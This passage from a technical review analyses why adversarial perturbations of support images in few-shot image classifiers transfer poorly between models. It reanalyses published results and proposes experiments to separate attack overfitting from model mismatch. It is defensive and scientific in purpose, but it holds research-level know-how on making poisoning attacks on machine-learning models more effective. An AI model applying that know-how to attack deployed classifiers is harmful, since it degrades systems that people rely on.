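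The number of free values makes overfitting a somewhat more likely explanation by the shared-perturbation criterion. With three examples of 20 inputs each, the attacker can set 60 numbers to any value, and steering two models to $y_{\text{bad}}$ imposes only two conditions, so a set of examples that steers both probably exists. Nobody appears to have looked for one by attacking two seeds together. The count would be much weaker evidence for support images under a tight limit $\epsilon$.

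Anwar and colleagues also compared transformers with ordinary least squares, the textbook method for linear regression, which earlier researchers had suggested that GPT-2 models learn to imitate. When the attacker computed the examples on least squares, some transformers still predicted much the same values as least squares. When the attacker computed them on a transformer, the two predictions differed widely, and the gap grew as $y_{\text{bad}}$ became less plausible. Anwar and colleagues infer that transformers have weaknesses that least squares lacks. This is a real difference between the learners, but where an attack on least squares steers both, there is a shared attack that the attacker who started from the transformer did not find.

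### Task shift and semantic shift

Tasks can also be mismatched while the model stays the same. *Generate Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Few-Shot Learning* (Hu, Zou et al., NeurIPS 2024) studies a single pattern that the attacker adds to every query image, leaving the support images clean. The attacker has the victim's feature extractor but doesn't know what data it was trained on or which few-shot tasks users will give it.

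An established method for computing such patterns fools ordinary classifiers on 89.4 per cent of images on average, but in 5-way 1-shot tasks it fooled one few-shot learner on 47.7 per cent and another on 66.5 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to two differences. The first, task shift, is that the attacker computes the pattern against one fixed classifier, with 64 classes in their setting, while the victim builds a new classifier for each small task. The second, semantic shift, is that the images and classes in those tasks differ from the ones in training.

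To test task shift, they kept the training classes, sampled new images of them, and varied the number of classes per task from 5 to 64 and the number of support images per class from 1 to 20. The pattern worked less well the further a task was from the original 64-way problem. Part of this decline may be arithmetic, because a pattern that makes a classifier give the same answer to every query is wrong 98 per cent of the time with 64 equally common classes but only 80 per cent with five. The same ceiling makes the fall from 89.4 per cent look worse than it is.

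The next experiments avoid that problem by keeping the test tasks fixed and changing only how the attacker computes the pattern. The table shows success rates in per cent against one victim, with changes of up to 10/255.

| What the attacker computes the pattern against | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| The original 64-way classifier | 65.1 | 61.7 |
| Small practice tasks from another dataset | 70.9 | 68.9 |
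| Small practice tasks from the victim's own training data | 76.8 | 74.7 |
| Practice tasks from another dataset, classified by class averages | 80.0 | 77.7 |

Using practice tasks shaped like the real ones added 6 to 7 points, and drawing those tasks from the victim's own training data added about 6 more. A real attacker does not have that data, but replacing the trained practice classifier with plain class averages worked even better. Hu and colleagues argue that training a classifier on the other dataset's labels ties the pattern to that dataset.

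They describe the original problem as a shift, and the tasks did differ. But their remedy found patterns of the same permitted size that work on the new tasks, so the first pattern had overfitted to the 64-way classifier. The transfer experiment on Simple CNAPs can't have failed for this reason, because the surrogate and target were given the same tasks.

### Why the joint attack loses more than the swap attack

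On neither target in Scenario C did the joint attack keep the clear lead over the swap attack that it had in the white-box setting, and with FiLM switched off in ResNet18 A it fell behind. This is a serious difficulty for the mismatch view, because if mismatch is a single quantity, differences between the models' features should weaken both attacks alike.

The best reply is that the swap attack exploits only the surrogate's features, while the joint attack also exploits how the surrogate adapts. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the surrogate adapted through FiLM layers that neither target had.

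Suppose, for illustration, that the joint attack does 50 points of harm through the features and 40 through the adaptation step, while the swap attack does 60 through the features alone. If half of the harm through the features survives on the target and none of the harm through adaptation does, the joint attack goes from leading 90 to 60 to trailing 25 to 30. This can happen because both attacks work under the same limit, and the joint attack uses part of it on changes aimed at the adaptation step rather than the features.

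This reply explains the lost lead, but it also partly supports the overfitting view. The two attacks start from different photographs, so the comparison isn't exact, but the swap attack's greater harm on ResNet18 A without FiLM suggests that a more harmful support set was possible within the same limit. If so, mismatch can't be the reason the joint attack fell behind there. The joint attacker had relied on a part of the surrogate that the target lacked. If that is why the attack fell behind, it should keep its lead whenever the surrogate and target adapt in the same way and differ only in their main weights.

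## What the few-shot experiments show about each explanation

Oldewage and colleagues ran an experiment that meets this condition. They computed both attacks on ResNet18 A with its FiLM layers switched off, then used them against ResNet18 B, which has no FiLM layers. Without FiLM, a support image affects the classifier only through its class average, so these two models adapt in the same way and differ only in their main weights. They also used the attacks against ResNet18 A with FiLM switched on. The tasks came from ILSVRC 2012, and the table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows results for the hot start, a remedy that combines the two attacks.

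| Limit | Model | Clean | Joint attack | Swap attack | Hot start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon = 0.3$ | ResNet18 A, FiLM off (surrogate) | 52.1 | 20.1 | 46.3 | 22.0 |
| | ResNet18 A with FiLM | 55.8 | 31.5 | 28.7 | 35.2 |
| | ResNet18 B, no FiLM | 43.6 | 36.1 | 32.2 | 36.4 |
| $\epsilon = 0.1$ | ResNet18 A, FiLM off (surrogate) | 54.1 | 16.0 | 50.9 | 16.1 |
| | ResNet18 A with FiLM | 58.1 | 46.2 | 41.1 | 48.5 |
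| | ResNet18 B, no FiLM | 45.7 | 41.8 | 35.7 | 43.1 |

The joint attack did better than the swap attack on the surrogate but worse on ResNet18 B. At the larger limit, it was 26 points ahead on the surrogate and 4 points behind on ResNet18 B. At the smaller limit, it was 35 points ahead on the surrogate and 6 behind on ResNet18 B. A difference in the adaptation step can't explain this reversal, because both models used the same one. Such a difference may still contribute to poor transfer on CIFAR-100, where the surrogate had FiLM layers and the targets did not.

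That leaves the main weights. The joint attack probably relies on details of ResNet18 A's features that ResNet18 B lacks. This could be overfitting, if some other joint attack within the limit would have harmed both models, or mismatch if none would have. The swap attack was not weakened, as it should have been if the two models' features were generally mismatched.

Harm to the surrogate also poorly predicted harm to other models. The joint attack harmed the surrogate less at the larger limit than at the smaller one, but harmed both targets about twice as much. Larger changes may disturb any network more, whatever their pattern.

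### A swap attack that does more harm away from its surrogate

The swap attack did more damage to both targets than to the surrogate network it was computed on. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, the surrogate lost 5.8 points, ResNet18 B lost 11.4 and ResNet18 A with FiLM lost 27.1. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the losses were 3.2, 10.0 and 17.0. Overfitting and mismatch would both make an attack weaker on another model, so neither predicts this result. Oldewage and colleagues do not comment on it.

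The target with FiLM was probably easier to harm than the surrogate because the altered support images also distort its FiLM values, a weakness the surrogate did not have.

ResNet18 B has no FiLM layers, so it needs a different explanation. The weak result on ResNet18 A may arise because the swap attack only tries to make the surrogate misclassify each picture, as any other class. Five altered wrens might end up near the averages for finches, gulls, owls and so on, and these shifts would partly cancel when the learner averages them. This would not explain the stronger result on ResNet18 B. That model may be less robust to heavily altered pictures of any sort, but then the joint attack should also have worked better on it, unless that attack's changes are smaller on average within the same limit. The published figures do not include the average size of the changes.

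Whatever its cause, the swap result shows that a support set within the limit of $\epsilon = 0.3$ can harm ResNet18 B by at least 11.4 points. The joint attack's harm fell from 32.0 points on the surrogate to 7.5 on ResNet18 B, so at least 3.9 points of that 24.5-point drop were not due to ResNet18 B being hard to harm. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the minimum is 6.1 points of a 34.2-point drop. The true figures are probably higher, because the swap attack is unlikely to be the best attack on ResNet18 B. The comparison is inexact, since the swap attack alters different photographs. It also can't show how much of the drop is due to overfitting and how much to mismatch, because the swap images harmed the surrogate so little that they hardly count as a shared attack.

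### Starting from the swap attack's solution

Oldewage and colleagues suspected that the joint attack might settle on a peak of the loss that other feature extractors don't share, while the swap attack finds a more robust one. This is a version of the overfitting explanation. Their remedy, the hot start, uses the first half of the optimisation steps to attack the support images as if they were queries, as the swap attack does. The second half runs the joint attack, starting from the resulting images.

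The hot start didn't help. On ResNet18 B, accuracy was 36.4 per cent after the hot-start attack and 36.1 after the ordinary joint attack at the larger limit, and 43.1 and 41.8 at the smaller one. On ResNet18 A with FiLM, the hot start was clearly worse, by 3.7 and 2.3 points. On the surrogate, it came within two points of the ordinary attack at the larger limit and matched it at the smaller one, so 50 joint steps were nearly as effective there as the full attack.

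This is weak evidence against overfitting because nothing kept the search near its starting point. In the experiments where the paper gives a step size, 50 steps could move a pixel by 1.5 to 2.8 times $\epsilon$. A pixel that began the joint half at one edge of the permitted range could therefore end on the other side of its original value.

The result arguably fits overfitting better than mismatch. The swap attack alone brought ResNet18 B down to 32.2 per cent, but a search that began with the same sort of perturbation and then switched to the joint objective ended at 36.4 per cent. The joint half seems to have replaced changes that worked on ResNet18 B with changes that suited the surrogate. Confirming this would require knowing how the images performed on ResNet18 B at the halfway point, which the paper does not report.

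### Relabelling

Oldewage and colleagues tested the remaining remedies on CIFAR-100, under the conditions of Scenario C unless otherwise marked in the table. The surrogate's FiLM layers are switched on again, and the target is ResNet18 B. All figures are percentage accuracies.

| Remedy | Surrogate: clean | Joint | Swap | ResNet18 B: clean | Joint | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 40.1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
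| Relabelling | 52.6 | 4.0 | 16.5 | 43.9 | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Dropout of whole blocks (1%) | 44.6 | 5.4 | 9.8 | 42.3 | 29.7 | 31.5 |
| Dropout of single layers (2%) | 44.5 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 38.3 | 26.5 | 30.5 |
| Gaussian dropout (0.5%) | 47.4 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 39.0 | 27.1 | 29.9 |
| Shuffling, half altered | 55.7 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 31.0 |
| Shuffling, a fifth altered | 68.8 | 32.4 | 44.6 | 55.1 | 51.7 | 48.4 |

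The target's clean accuracy varies from row to row even though none of these remedies changes the target, probably because the rows use different samples of tasks. Comparing the two attacks within a row is therefore safer than comparing one attack across rows, and relative drops in accuracy are safer to compare than raw accuracies.

Relabelling tests the mismatch explanation. If the two networks have different class boundaries, an attacker might do better by moving the surrogate's boundaries closer to the target's. To do this, the target labels the clean support images, and the surrogate uses those labels instead of the true ones. If the target classifies two of five wrens as finches, those two images count towards the surrogate's finch average. The surrogate keeps its own features but makes mistakes more like the target's, and the attacker computes both attacks on it as usual.

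This was by far the most successful remedy. The relative drop on ResNet18 B doubled, from 28 to 56 per cent for the joint attack and from 25 to 51 per cent for the swap attack. Oldewage and colleagues acknowledge the improvement but treat it as a side result, because the joint attack still did not beat the swap attack by a margin they considered significant. The improvement is nonetheless the most informative number they published about why both attacks lose force.

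The harm to ResNet18 B rose from 11.2 to 24.7 points with changes of the same permitted size, so the original attack was far below the maximum possible harm. Roughly 13 points of the original shortfall came from the choice of perturbation rather than from the target's robustness. This assumes that the target received the altered images with their true labels, which the paper implies but does not state.

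The result also supports mismatch as Oldewage and colleagues meant it. The attack improved once the surrogate's boundaries resembled the target's, with the features and optimiser unchanged.

Under the stricter definition, the same result points towards overfitting. The relabelled joint attack left the surrogate at 4.0 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the original attack, but did twice as much damage to ResNet18 B. If both figures hold for the same pair of classifiers, a much better shared perturbation existed and the original attack missed it. They may not, because the 4.0 per cent comes from a surrogate that adapted to the target's labels, and nobody has reported what the same images do to a surrogate that adapts to the true labels. The relabelled surrogate was nearly as accurate on clean tasks as the ordinary one, so the two surrogates are probably similar.

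The swap attack became stronger on the target but weaker on the surrogate, where accuracy rose from 6.6 to 16.5 per cent. This looks more like model mismatch than attack overfitting, since the attack had to do less harm to one model to do more harm to the other.

In practice, the definition matters less than what the attacker knew. The relabelling attacker had the target's label for every support image, and an attacker without those labels might not have been able to find the better perturbation. Labels from another source might also have helped, because replacing a few labels changes the surrogate's averages, which could make the attack less dependent on their exact position, much as an extra surrogate would. The paper does not test labels from a third network, which would have shown whether the benefit came from the target's labels in particular. Even with relabelling, the joint attack's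 relative drop is 92 per cent on the surrogate and 56 per cent on the target, so much of the gap remains unexplained.

### Dropout

Dropout is a standard way to stop a network from overfitting. During training, it switches off random parts of the network so that nothing can depend too heavily on any one of them. Oldewage and colleagues applied it to the surrogate while computing the attack, and only to the FiLM layers. One version switches off the FiLM layers of a whole block of the ResNet at once, setting the scale to 1 and the shift to 0, and another switches off single layers. The Gaussian version leaves the layers on and adds noise to their values with standard deviation

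$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{1-d}}$$

where $d$ is the dropout rate. At their rate of 0.5 per cent, this is about 0.07.

The joint attack's relative drop on ResNet18 B was 30 or 31 per cent with dropout, compared with 28 without. This gain is small and may not be real, because clean accuracies differ by up to four points between rows. The joint attack's lead over the swap attack widened to 4.0 points with dropout of single layers, but mainly because the swap attack did worse, with its relative drop going from 25 per cent to 20.

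Even a large improvement would have been hard to interpret, because dropout could have helped either by preventing overfitting to the FiLM values or by reducing the mismatch between the models. The target, ResNet18 B, has no FiLM layers, so each time dropout switches one off in the surrogate, the surrogate becomes slightly more like the target. The main weights stayed the same throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether the attack overfitted to them.

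In the ImageNet experiment, the attack cannot depend on FiLM at all, because the surrogate has no active FiLM layers. The joint attack still caused a relative drop of only 17 per cent on ResNet18 B at $\epsilon = 0.3$. The datasets differ, but this result makes it unlikely that dependence on FiLM is the main obstacle to transfer.

A dropout rate of 1 per cent is hard to reconcile with the reported 11-point fall in the surrogate's clean accuracy, from 55.5 to 44.6 per cent. A ResNet18 has eight residual blocks. If each loses its FiLM layers independently in 1 per cent of passes, at least one block loses them in about 8 per cent of passes. Even if the classifier got every query wrong in those passes, clean accuracy would fall by only about 4 points. Switching off all the FiLM layers lowered accuracy by only 4 points in the original transfer experiment. The stated rate may not be the chance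 of switching off a block in a given pass, or the surrogate may have differed in some other way.

The baseline row, without dropout, repeats the target accuracies of Scenario C exactly but gives different figures for the surrogate, including 10.9 per cent under the swap attack instead of 6.6. The target and surrogate results in that row may therefore come from different runs, which is another reason not to read much into a gain of two or three percentage points.

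### Shuffling the clean images

Oldewage and colleagues tested whether the attack overfits to the clean images that accompany the adversarial ones in the support set. While optimising the attack, they swapped clean images in and out so that it could not rely on a fixed group.

To avoid giving the attacker extra data, they took the clean images from the support set itself. In one setting, the attacker altered half of the images and used half as many clean images as altered ones during the optimisation. With a support set of 100, that would be 50 altered images and, at any time, 25 of the 50 clean ones. In the other setting, the attacker altered a fifth of the images and used one and a half times as many clean ones, which would be 20 altered images and 30 of the 80 clean ones.

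With half of the images altered, shuffling barely changed the joint attack's relative drop on ResNet18 B, which was 27 per cent with shuffling and 28 per cent without. The shuffled attack was only slightly weaker on the surrogate, where it left 6.3 per cent accuracy, so it evidently did not depend on a fixed set of clean images. It still transferred no better, which counts against the idea that such dependence was the main problem.

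This isn't a strong test, however, because an attack optimised with changing combinations of the same 50 clean images can still adapt to those 50. If the final test combined the attack with all 50, it also used twice as many clean images as the attack was combined with during optimisation, so the attack would have shifted the averages less than intended. The paper does not report how many clean images were present in the final test.

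The other setting is even harder to interpret. The joint attack lowered ResNet18 B's accuracy by only 6 per cent in relative terms, and the swap attack lowered it by 12 per cent. Oldewage and colleagues attribute the poor result to the smaller share of altered images. That is reasonable, but there is no comparison run in which a fifth of the images were altered without shuffling.

The white-box test is the closest comparison, since it also altered a fifth of the images on CIFAR-100. With a limit only a sixth as large, it cut the surrogate's accuracy by 86 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the shuffled attack. But the swap attack, which doesn't use shuffling, was also weaker in this setting, at 35 per cent compared with 53 per cent in the white-box test. Clean accuracy on the surrogate was also much higher, at 68.8 per cent compared with about 55 in the other runs. The tasks must have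 been easier or harder to poison for some reason unrelated to shuffling, so this setting provides almost no evidence about the remedy.

### New queries and new tasks

Overfitting to the seed queries is easier to rule out as the main cause, because the white-box test measured it on ten image collections. The share of the damage that survives on unseen queries is

$$\frac{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{unseen}}}{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{seed}}}$$

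where $a_{\text{seed}}$ and $a_{\text{unseen}}$ are the accuracies under attack. It comes to 74 per cent on ILSVRC 2012, 90 per cent on CIFAR-100, and between 68 per cent (MNIST) and 91 per cent (Aircraft) across all ten.

Changing the model weakens the attack far more than changing the queries. In Scenario C, the joint attack lowered accuracy by 50.9 points on the surrogate but by only 11.2 points on ResNet18 B, or 22 per cent as much. In the white-box test, the joint attack still beat the swap attack by 12 to 58 points on unseen queries, so new queries don't explain why it loses that lead in transfer either.

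These shares slightly overstate how well the attack generalises. Accuracy can't fall below zero, and on several collections the joint attack had almost reached zero on the seed queries, so any further specialisation to those queries would raise the loss with almost no effect on accuracy. But this hidden effect would have to be implausibly large to close the gap between 90 and 22 per cent.

Tan and colleagues went further and varied the task itself. Their attacker alters all five support images of one class, and redraws the other classes and all the queries at every step. This averages the gradient over classes and queries, as other attackers average it over surrogates. They tested a RelationNet and a cross-attention network, which compare queries with averaged support features in more elaborate ways than prototypical networks do. They limited the perturbation to 12/255 and computed 50 altered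 support sets for each of 35 classes from Mini-ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs.

They measured success as the share of queries from the attacked class that the classifier assigned to another class. They show the rates only in bar charts without printed values, and call the rates for altered images in new tasks "exceptionally high". The rates include queries that the classifier would have got wrong without the attack, and on clean Mini-ImageNet tasks the two networks misclassify 27 and 21 per cent of queries.

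The longer follow-up paper, *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, added prototypical networks and perturbation limits of 6/255 and 3/255. The altered images stayed effective in new tasks even at the smaller limits, while perturbations moved to other photographs of the attacked class lost more of their effect. Altering one image instead of all five also made the attack less successful.

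So an attack can work across many companions and queries, at least on a fixed model. This doesn't contradict the failure of shuffling, because Tan and colleagues drew fresh pictures from a whole dataset, whereas the shuffling attacker reused a few dozen. They also altered every image of the attacked class, so its average included no clean images. It is unclear how much the redrawing contributed, because they didn't test the attack with fixed companions.

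Their follow-up also reports that when a prototypical network is given four of the five altered images as a class's support set, it assigns the fifth to that class 99.9 per cent of the time on Mini-ImageNet, compared with 67.9 per cent for clean images. The attack had evidently moved all five images to the same region of the feature space, far from genuine images of the class. The cross-attention network showed the same pattern, but the difference was much smaller for RelationNet.

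Images coordinated in this way don't necessarily depend on an exact combination. When they all move to one place, they keep most of their effect even if a few are missing. If the joint attack on Simple CNAPs behaves similarly, transfer would depend on whether ResNet18 B also maps the altered images to a cluster in the wrong place, which neither group tested.

### Whether the joint attack really loses its lead

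Oldewage and colleagues' confidence intervals suggest that at least one remedy made the joint attack transfer significantly better than the swap attack, although they conclude that none did. The next table gives the joint attack's lead on the target in percentage points, which is negative where the swap attack did more harm. The 95 per cent margins combine the published ones, treating the two measurements as independent.

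| Experiment | Target | Lead of the joint attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no remedy | ResNet18 B | 1.0 ± 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100, relabelling | ResNet18 B | 2.2 ± 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100, dropout of whole blocks | ResNet18 B | 1.8 ± 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100, dropout of single layers | ResNet18 B | 4.0 ± 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Gaussian dropout | ResNet18 B | 2.8 ± 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100, shuffling, half altered | ResNet18 B | 1.0 ± 2.6 |
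| CIFAR-100, shuffling, a fifth altered | ResNet18 B | −3.3 ± 0.6 |
| ImageNet, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | ResNet18 A with FiLM | −2.8 ± 0.9 |
| ImageNet, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | ResNet18 B | −3.9 ± 0.9 |
| ImageNet, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | ResNet18 A with FiLM | −5.1 ± 1.1 |
| ImageNet, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | ResNet18 B | −6.1 ± 0.9 |

With relabelling and two of the three kinds of dropout, the joint attack is ahead by more than the margin. In these cases the separate intervals for the two attacks don't overlap, which is a stricter test than significance requires. For relabelling the gap between the intervals is a tenth of a point, with one running from 18.0 to 20.4 per cent and the other from 20.5 to 22.3.

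With eleven comparisons, at least one lead is more likely to appear by chance. A common correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. Both dropout results would still pass, and relabelling would only just pass. The margins of error may also be wrong. If both attacks ran on the same tasks, as the single clean accuracy in each row suggests, some of the variation cancels and the margins should be narrower. They should be wider if the calculation treated many query sets from one task as independent.

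The simplest reading is that the joint attack has a small lead on ResNet18 B in this experiment with or without a remedy, and that the run without one was too imprecise to detect it. All six CIFAR-100 comparisons with half of the images altered favour the joint attack, with a precision-weighted average lead of 2.2 ± 0.8 points, and they differ from one another no more than expected from noise. The joint attack was already 1.0 point ahead without a remedy. Its lead was 4.0 points with dropout of single layers, but the increase has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so it could be chance and does not show that the remedy restored the lead.

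A two-point difference is small compared with the leads in the white-box test, but the joint attack's lead on this surrogate was already small, so CIFAR-100 provides weak evidence that the lead disappears on ResNet18 B. The ImageNet results are much clearer: the swap attack is ahead on both targets by at least three times that margin. However, the swap attack was oddly weak on its own surrogate in those runs. This may have exaggerated the joint attack's lead before transfer, but it doesn't explain why the joint attack ended up behind.

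## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most of the published comparisons changed more than one thing between surrogate and target, and none included a direct attack on ResNet18 B. Better tests require only public research models and image datasets. Nobody appears to have run the four tests proposed here on poisoned support sets, although researchers who attack ordinary classifiers have used parts of them.

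A prototypical network is a good model to test first because two copies of it can't differ in their adaptation step. Simple CNAPs could come next, with the FiLM layers enabled in every model.

### One attack, one change at a time

The experimenter computes one joint attack, keeps the altered images fixed, and then replaces the conditions of the optimisation one after another:

1. Test the surrogate with the original seed queries and clean support images.
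2. Replace the seed queries with fresh images of the same classes.
3. Replace the clean support images with the same number of fresh ones.
4. Replace the surrogate with a copy retrained by the same recipe from a new random start.
5. Replace the copy with a network of another architecture trained on the same data.

The numbers in this table are invented. Clean accuracy is 50 per cent throughout, and harm is the number of points the attack removes.

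| Condition | Accuracy under attack (%) | Harm | Effect lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed queries | 5 | 45 | |
| Fresh queries | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Fresh clean images | 18 | 32 | 8 |
| Retrained copy | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Other architecture | 38 | 12 | 8 |

The attack loses 33 of its 45 points. Mismatch can't explain the first 13, because the model has not changed yet. The next 12 are the gap due to the surrogate's particular weights, and the last 8 appear only when the architecture changes. In a real experiment clean accuracy would vary too, so each condition needs its own clean baseline.

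The retrained copy has to share the surrogate's training recipe as well as its architecture. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 using projected gradient descent with a limit of 4/255. The attack fooled that network on every image, but it fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 0.4 per cent. A direct attack on the adversarially trained network succeeded on 32.2 per cent, so its robustness accounts for only part of the failure to transfer. Downloaded weights can introduce a similar difference by accident. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that a widely used software library has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones, so two people attacking "ResNet-50" may be attacking different networks.

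### Why the order matters

In the invented example, using fresh clean images raises accuracy under attack by 8 points, and retraining then raises it by another 12. Suppose the experimenter retrains first, while keeping the original clean images, and accuracy under attack rises from 10 to 27 per cent. Retraining now adds 17 points, and fresh clean images add only 3 more. The total is 20 points either way, but the measured effect of fresh clean images is nearly three times as large in the first order as in the second.

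A crossed design avoids the problem by testing every combination. It has 12 conditions: old or new queries, old or new clean images, and three models. All 12 use the same altered images, so the only extra computation is adapting and classifying. Averaging the two orders would attribute 5.5 points to the clean images and 14.5 to the weights.

Separately, the two changes weaken the attack by 8 and 17 points, but together they weaken it by 20, not the 25 expected if their effects were additive. This overlap may mean that retraining weakens the attack partly by disrupting its dependence on the clean images.

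The models can be crossed as well. Awad and colleagues kept one attack fixed and averaged over every pairing of surrogate and target. If each model also takes a turn in both roles, the harm $h_{ij}$ from an attack on model $i$ to model $j$ splits into

$$h_{ij} = m + s_i + t_j + p_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $s_i$ shows how well attacks from surrogate $i$ travel, $t_j$ shows how easily target $j$ is harmed, and $p_{ij}$ is what remains for that pair. Five networks of each of two architectures give 90 ordered pairs. Mismatch between the architectures should make $p_{ij}$ lower across them than within them. Large differences in $s_i$ point to overfitting, as the one-sided transfer between MetaPoison's networks did.

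### Optimising on surrogate and target together

A low $p_{ij}$ still doesn't prove mismatch, because the attacker may have missed a perturbation that harms both models. The direct way to find out is to look for one with access to both:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; (1-\lambda)\, L_s(\delta) + \lambda\, L_t(\delta)$$

$L_s$ and $L_t$ are the losses of the surrogate and target after each adapts to the altered support set. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary attack, $\lambda = 1$ gives a direct attack on the target, and values in between trade off the two. A real attacker couldn't use $L_t$, so the experiment helps diagnose why transfer is poor but doesn't measure how dangerous the attack is.

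In the invented example, with fresh queries and clean images, the ordinary attack does 32 points of harm to the surrogate and 12 to the other architecture. Suppose that a direct attack on the other architecture does 30, and that the best joint search does 26 there while still doing 28 to the surrogate. If a shared attack has to do at least 25 points of harm to the surrogate, the 20 lost points split into

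$$\underbrace{32-30}_{\text{susceptibility: }2} \;+\; \underbrace{30-26}_{\text{mismatch: }4} \;+\; \underbrace{26-12}_{\text{overfitting: }14}$$

If the joint search had reached only 15 points on the target, the split would have been 2, 15 and 3, and mismatch would be the better explanation.

A perturbation that harms both models is conclusive for that pair, and the 14 points are then a minimum, since a better search could only raise them. A failed search is much weaker evidence, because projected gradient descent often misses good solutions. Before concluding that the models are mismatched, the experimenter should restart the search many times, including from the ordinary attack and from the direct attack on the target.

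A successful joint attack also needs to be tested on a third model. With 25 images to alter, the attack could meet the criterion for a shared perturbation by using some images against the surrogate and the rest against the target, without finding a weakness common to both. If the joint attack harms a third network much more than an attack on either model alone does, it has found a more general weakness, which an attacker could probably have found by adding any second surrogate.

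### More surrogates, more clean images and more steps

If an attack transfers poorly because it overfits to the surrogates it was computed on, using more surrogates should help. The experimenter could train 12 copies of the surrogate, hold back four as targets, and compute attacks on one, two, four and eight of the others. If overfitting is the cause, harm to the held-back copies should rise as surrogates are added, while the surrogates stay nearly as vulnerable as before. If the copies have no strong perturbation in common, adding surrogates should reduce the harm to the surrogates, because no single attack can work well on all of them. Simply averaging many gradients can also stall the search, as earlier work on ordinary classifiers found, so the optimiser should draw a few surrogates at random for each step.

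Training 12 copies takes a lot of compute. Zheng and colleagues needed less because they fine-tuned five pretrained networks for 40 more epochs at fairly high learning rates and treated the network at each epoch as a separate surrogate, for 200 in all. But networks saved from the same run resemble each other, so 40 of them provide less variety than 40 independently trained copies.

The same approach works for clean support images. The attacker optimises against one, four, 16 or 64 sets of clean images from a large pool, and the experimenter tests the attack with images from outside the pool. Each set should contain as many clean images as the final test uses, which the published shuffling experiment may not have ensured.

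A different kind of test is to vary the number of attack steps. If the attack overfits, harm to the target should peak and then fall while harm to the surrogate keeps growing. Such a peak would be strong evidence of overfitting, because the images saved at the peak are a better attack on the target than later ones within the same perturbation limit, provided they already harm the surrogate enough.

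Saving the images every ten steps during one long run would vary the attack's length while keeping the step size fixed. Separate runs of different lengths would change both under the settings of Oldewage and colleagues. They set the step size to $\gamma = r\,\epsilon/L$, where $L$ is the number of steps and $r$ a constant, so doubling the steps halves the size of each.

Random variation can also produce an apparent peak. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports targeted attacks on six commercial models that accept both images and text, with 100 image pairs per model. Average success was 69.5 per cent after 100 steps, 85.5 after 300, 82.5 after 400 and 84.5 after 500. Even if all 600 trials at each setting were independent, the standard error of the drop from 300 to 400 steps would be about 2.1 points,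 so a fall of 3 points could easily be chance. Success fell on all six models, but this adds only limited extra evidence because they all faced the same 100 pairs, and a few awkward pairs could have lowered every score. The recovery at 500 steps also fits poorly with steadily worsening overfitting.

A real peak in transfer can have a cause other than overfitting. Zheng and colleagues ran three existing attacks for only ten steps because longer runs made them worse, and ran most of the others for 200 steps. They also warn that momentum can accumulate too much gradient and hinder an attack. A drop in transfer therefore suggests overfitting only if harm to the surrogate, measured on fresh queries, is still rising.

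### Models that differ by degrees

The last test keeps the attack procedure fixed and varies how similar the target is to the surrogate. One way is to branch the training. Copies that share 90 per cent of their training and then see the remaining data in different orders should end up more alike than copies that share half of it or none. All the copies have the same architecture and should reach about the same accuracy, so they differ mainly in how closely they resemble the surrogate.

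The experimenter should measure how similar two models are rather than assume it, for example by taking the cosine between their gradients with respect to the support images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues use an alternative measure that ignores pixels to which a model hardly responds. They mark each pixel value as positive, negative or insensitive, depending on whether its gradient passes a threshold, and take the cosine between the two models' maps.

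At each level of similarity between the models, the experimenter records the harm that transfers and the harm that joint optimisation achieves. If mismatch is responsible, both should fall as the models become less similar. If the attack overfits, the transferred harm should fall even at small differences between the models, while the harm from joint optimisation stays high.

Using one simple attack throughout matters because a better optimiser can change the transfer rate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that projected gradient descent transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to three other ordinary classifiers on 2.8 per cent of images on average, while OPS, the attack that averages over many random transformations, reached 14.3 per cent. Among four adversarially trained classifiers, the averages were 5.8 and 5.9 per cent respectively. They conclude that transfer among robust models comes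 more from shared sensitivity than from attack design. However, the similar averages may hide a difference between the attacks. OPS was much weaker than projected gradient descent when used directly on the robust models, so a larger share of its successes transferred.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Overfitting predicts | Mismatch predicts | Would count against overfitting | Would count against mismatch |
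|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh queries and clean images, same model | Much of the effect disappears | No loss from this change | Almost no loss, for these two kinds of overfitting | Most of the total loss occurs here |
| Joint optimisation | One perturbation strongly harms both models | No such perturbation exists | Many varied searches fail | One search succeeds |
| Third model | The joint attack harms it more than single-model attacks do | Little or no improvement | No improvement with several third models | Large improvement |
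| More surrogates from one recipe | Held-back copies suffer more, surrogates about as much as before | Surrogates suffer less | Held-back copies gain nothing | Harm to both ends up high |
| More steps | Harm to the target peaks, then falls | Harm to both levels off | Harm to the target keeps pace with harm to the surrogate | A clear peak while harm to the surrogate grows |
| Graded similarity | Transferred harm falls, joint optimum stays high | Both fall together | Both fall together | Joint optimum stays high for distant models |

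Joint optimisation deserves the most weight because it tests the definition directly. The step test is the weakest because the lack of a peak rules out only one form of overfitting. MetaPoison's poisons overfitted to a single surrogate, yet longer optimisation on an ensemble kept helping. Mixed results are likely. Poor transfer could come from overfitting between copies of one network and from real mismatch between a convolutional network and a transformer.

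### Noise, swap and direct-attack controls

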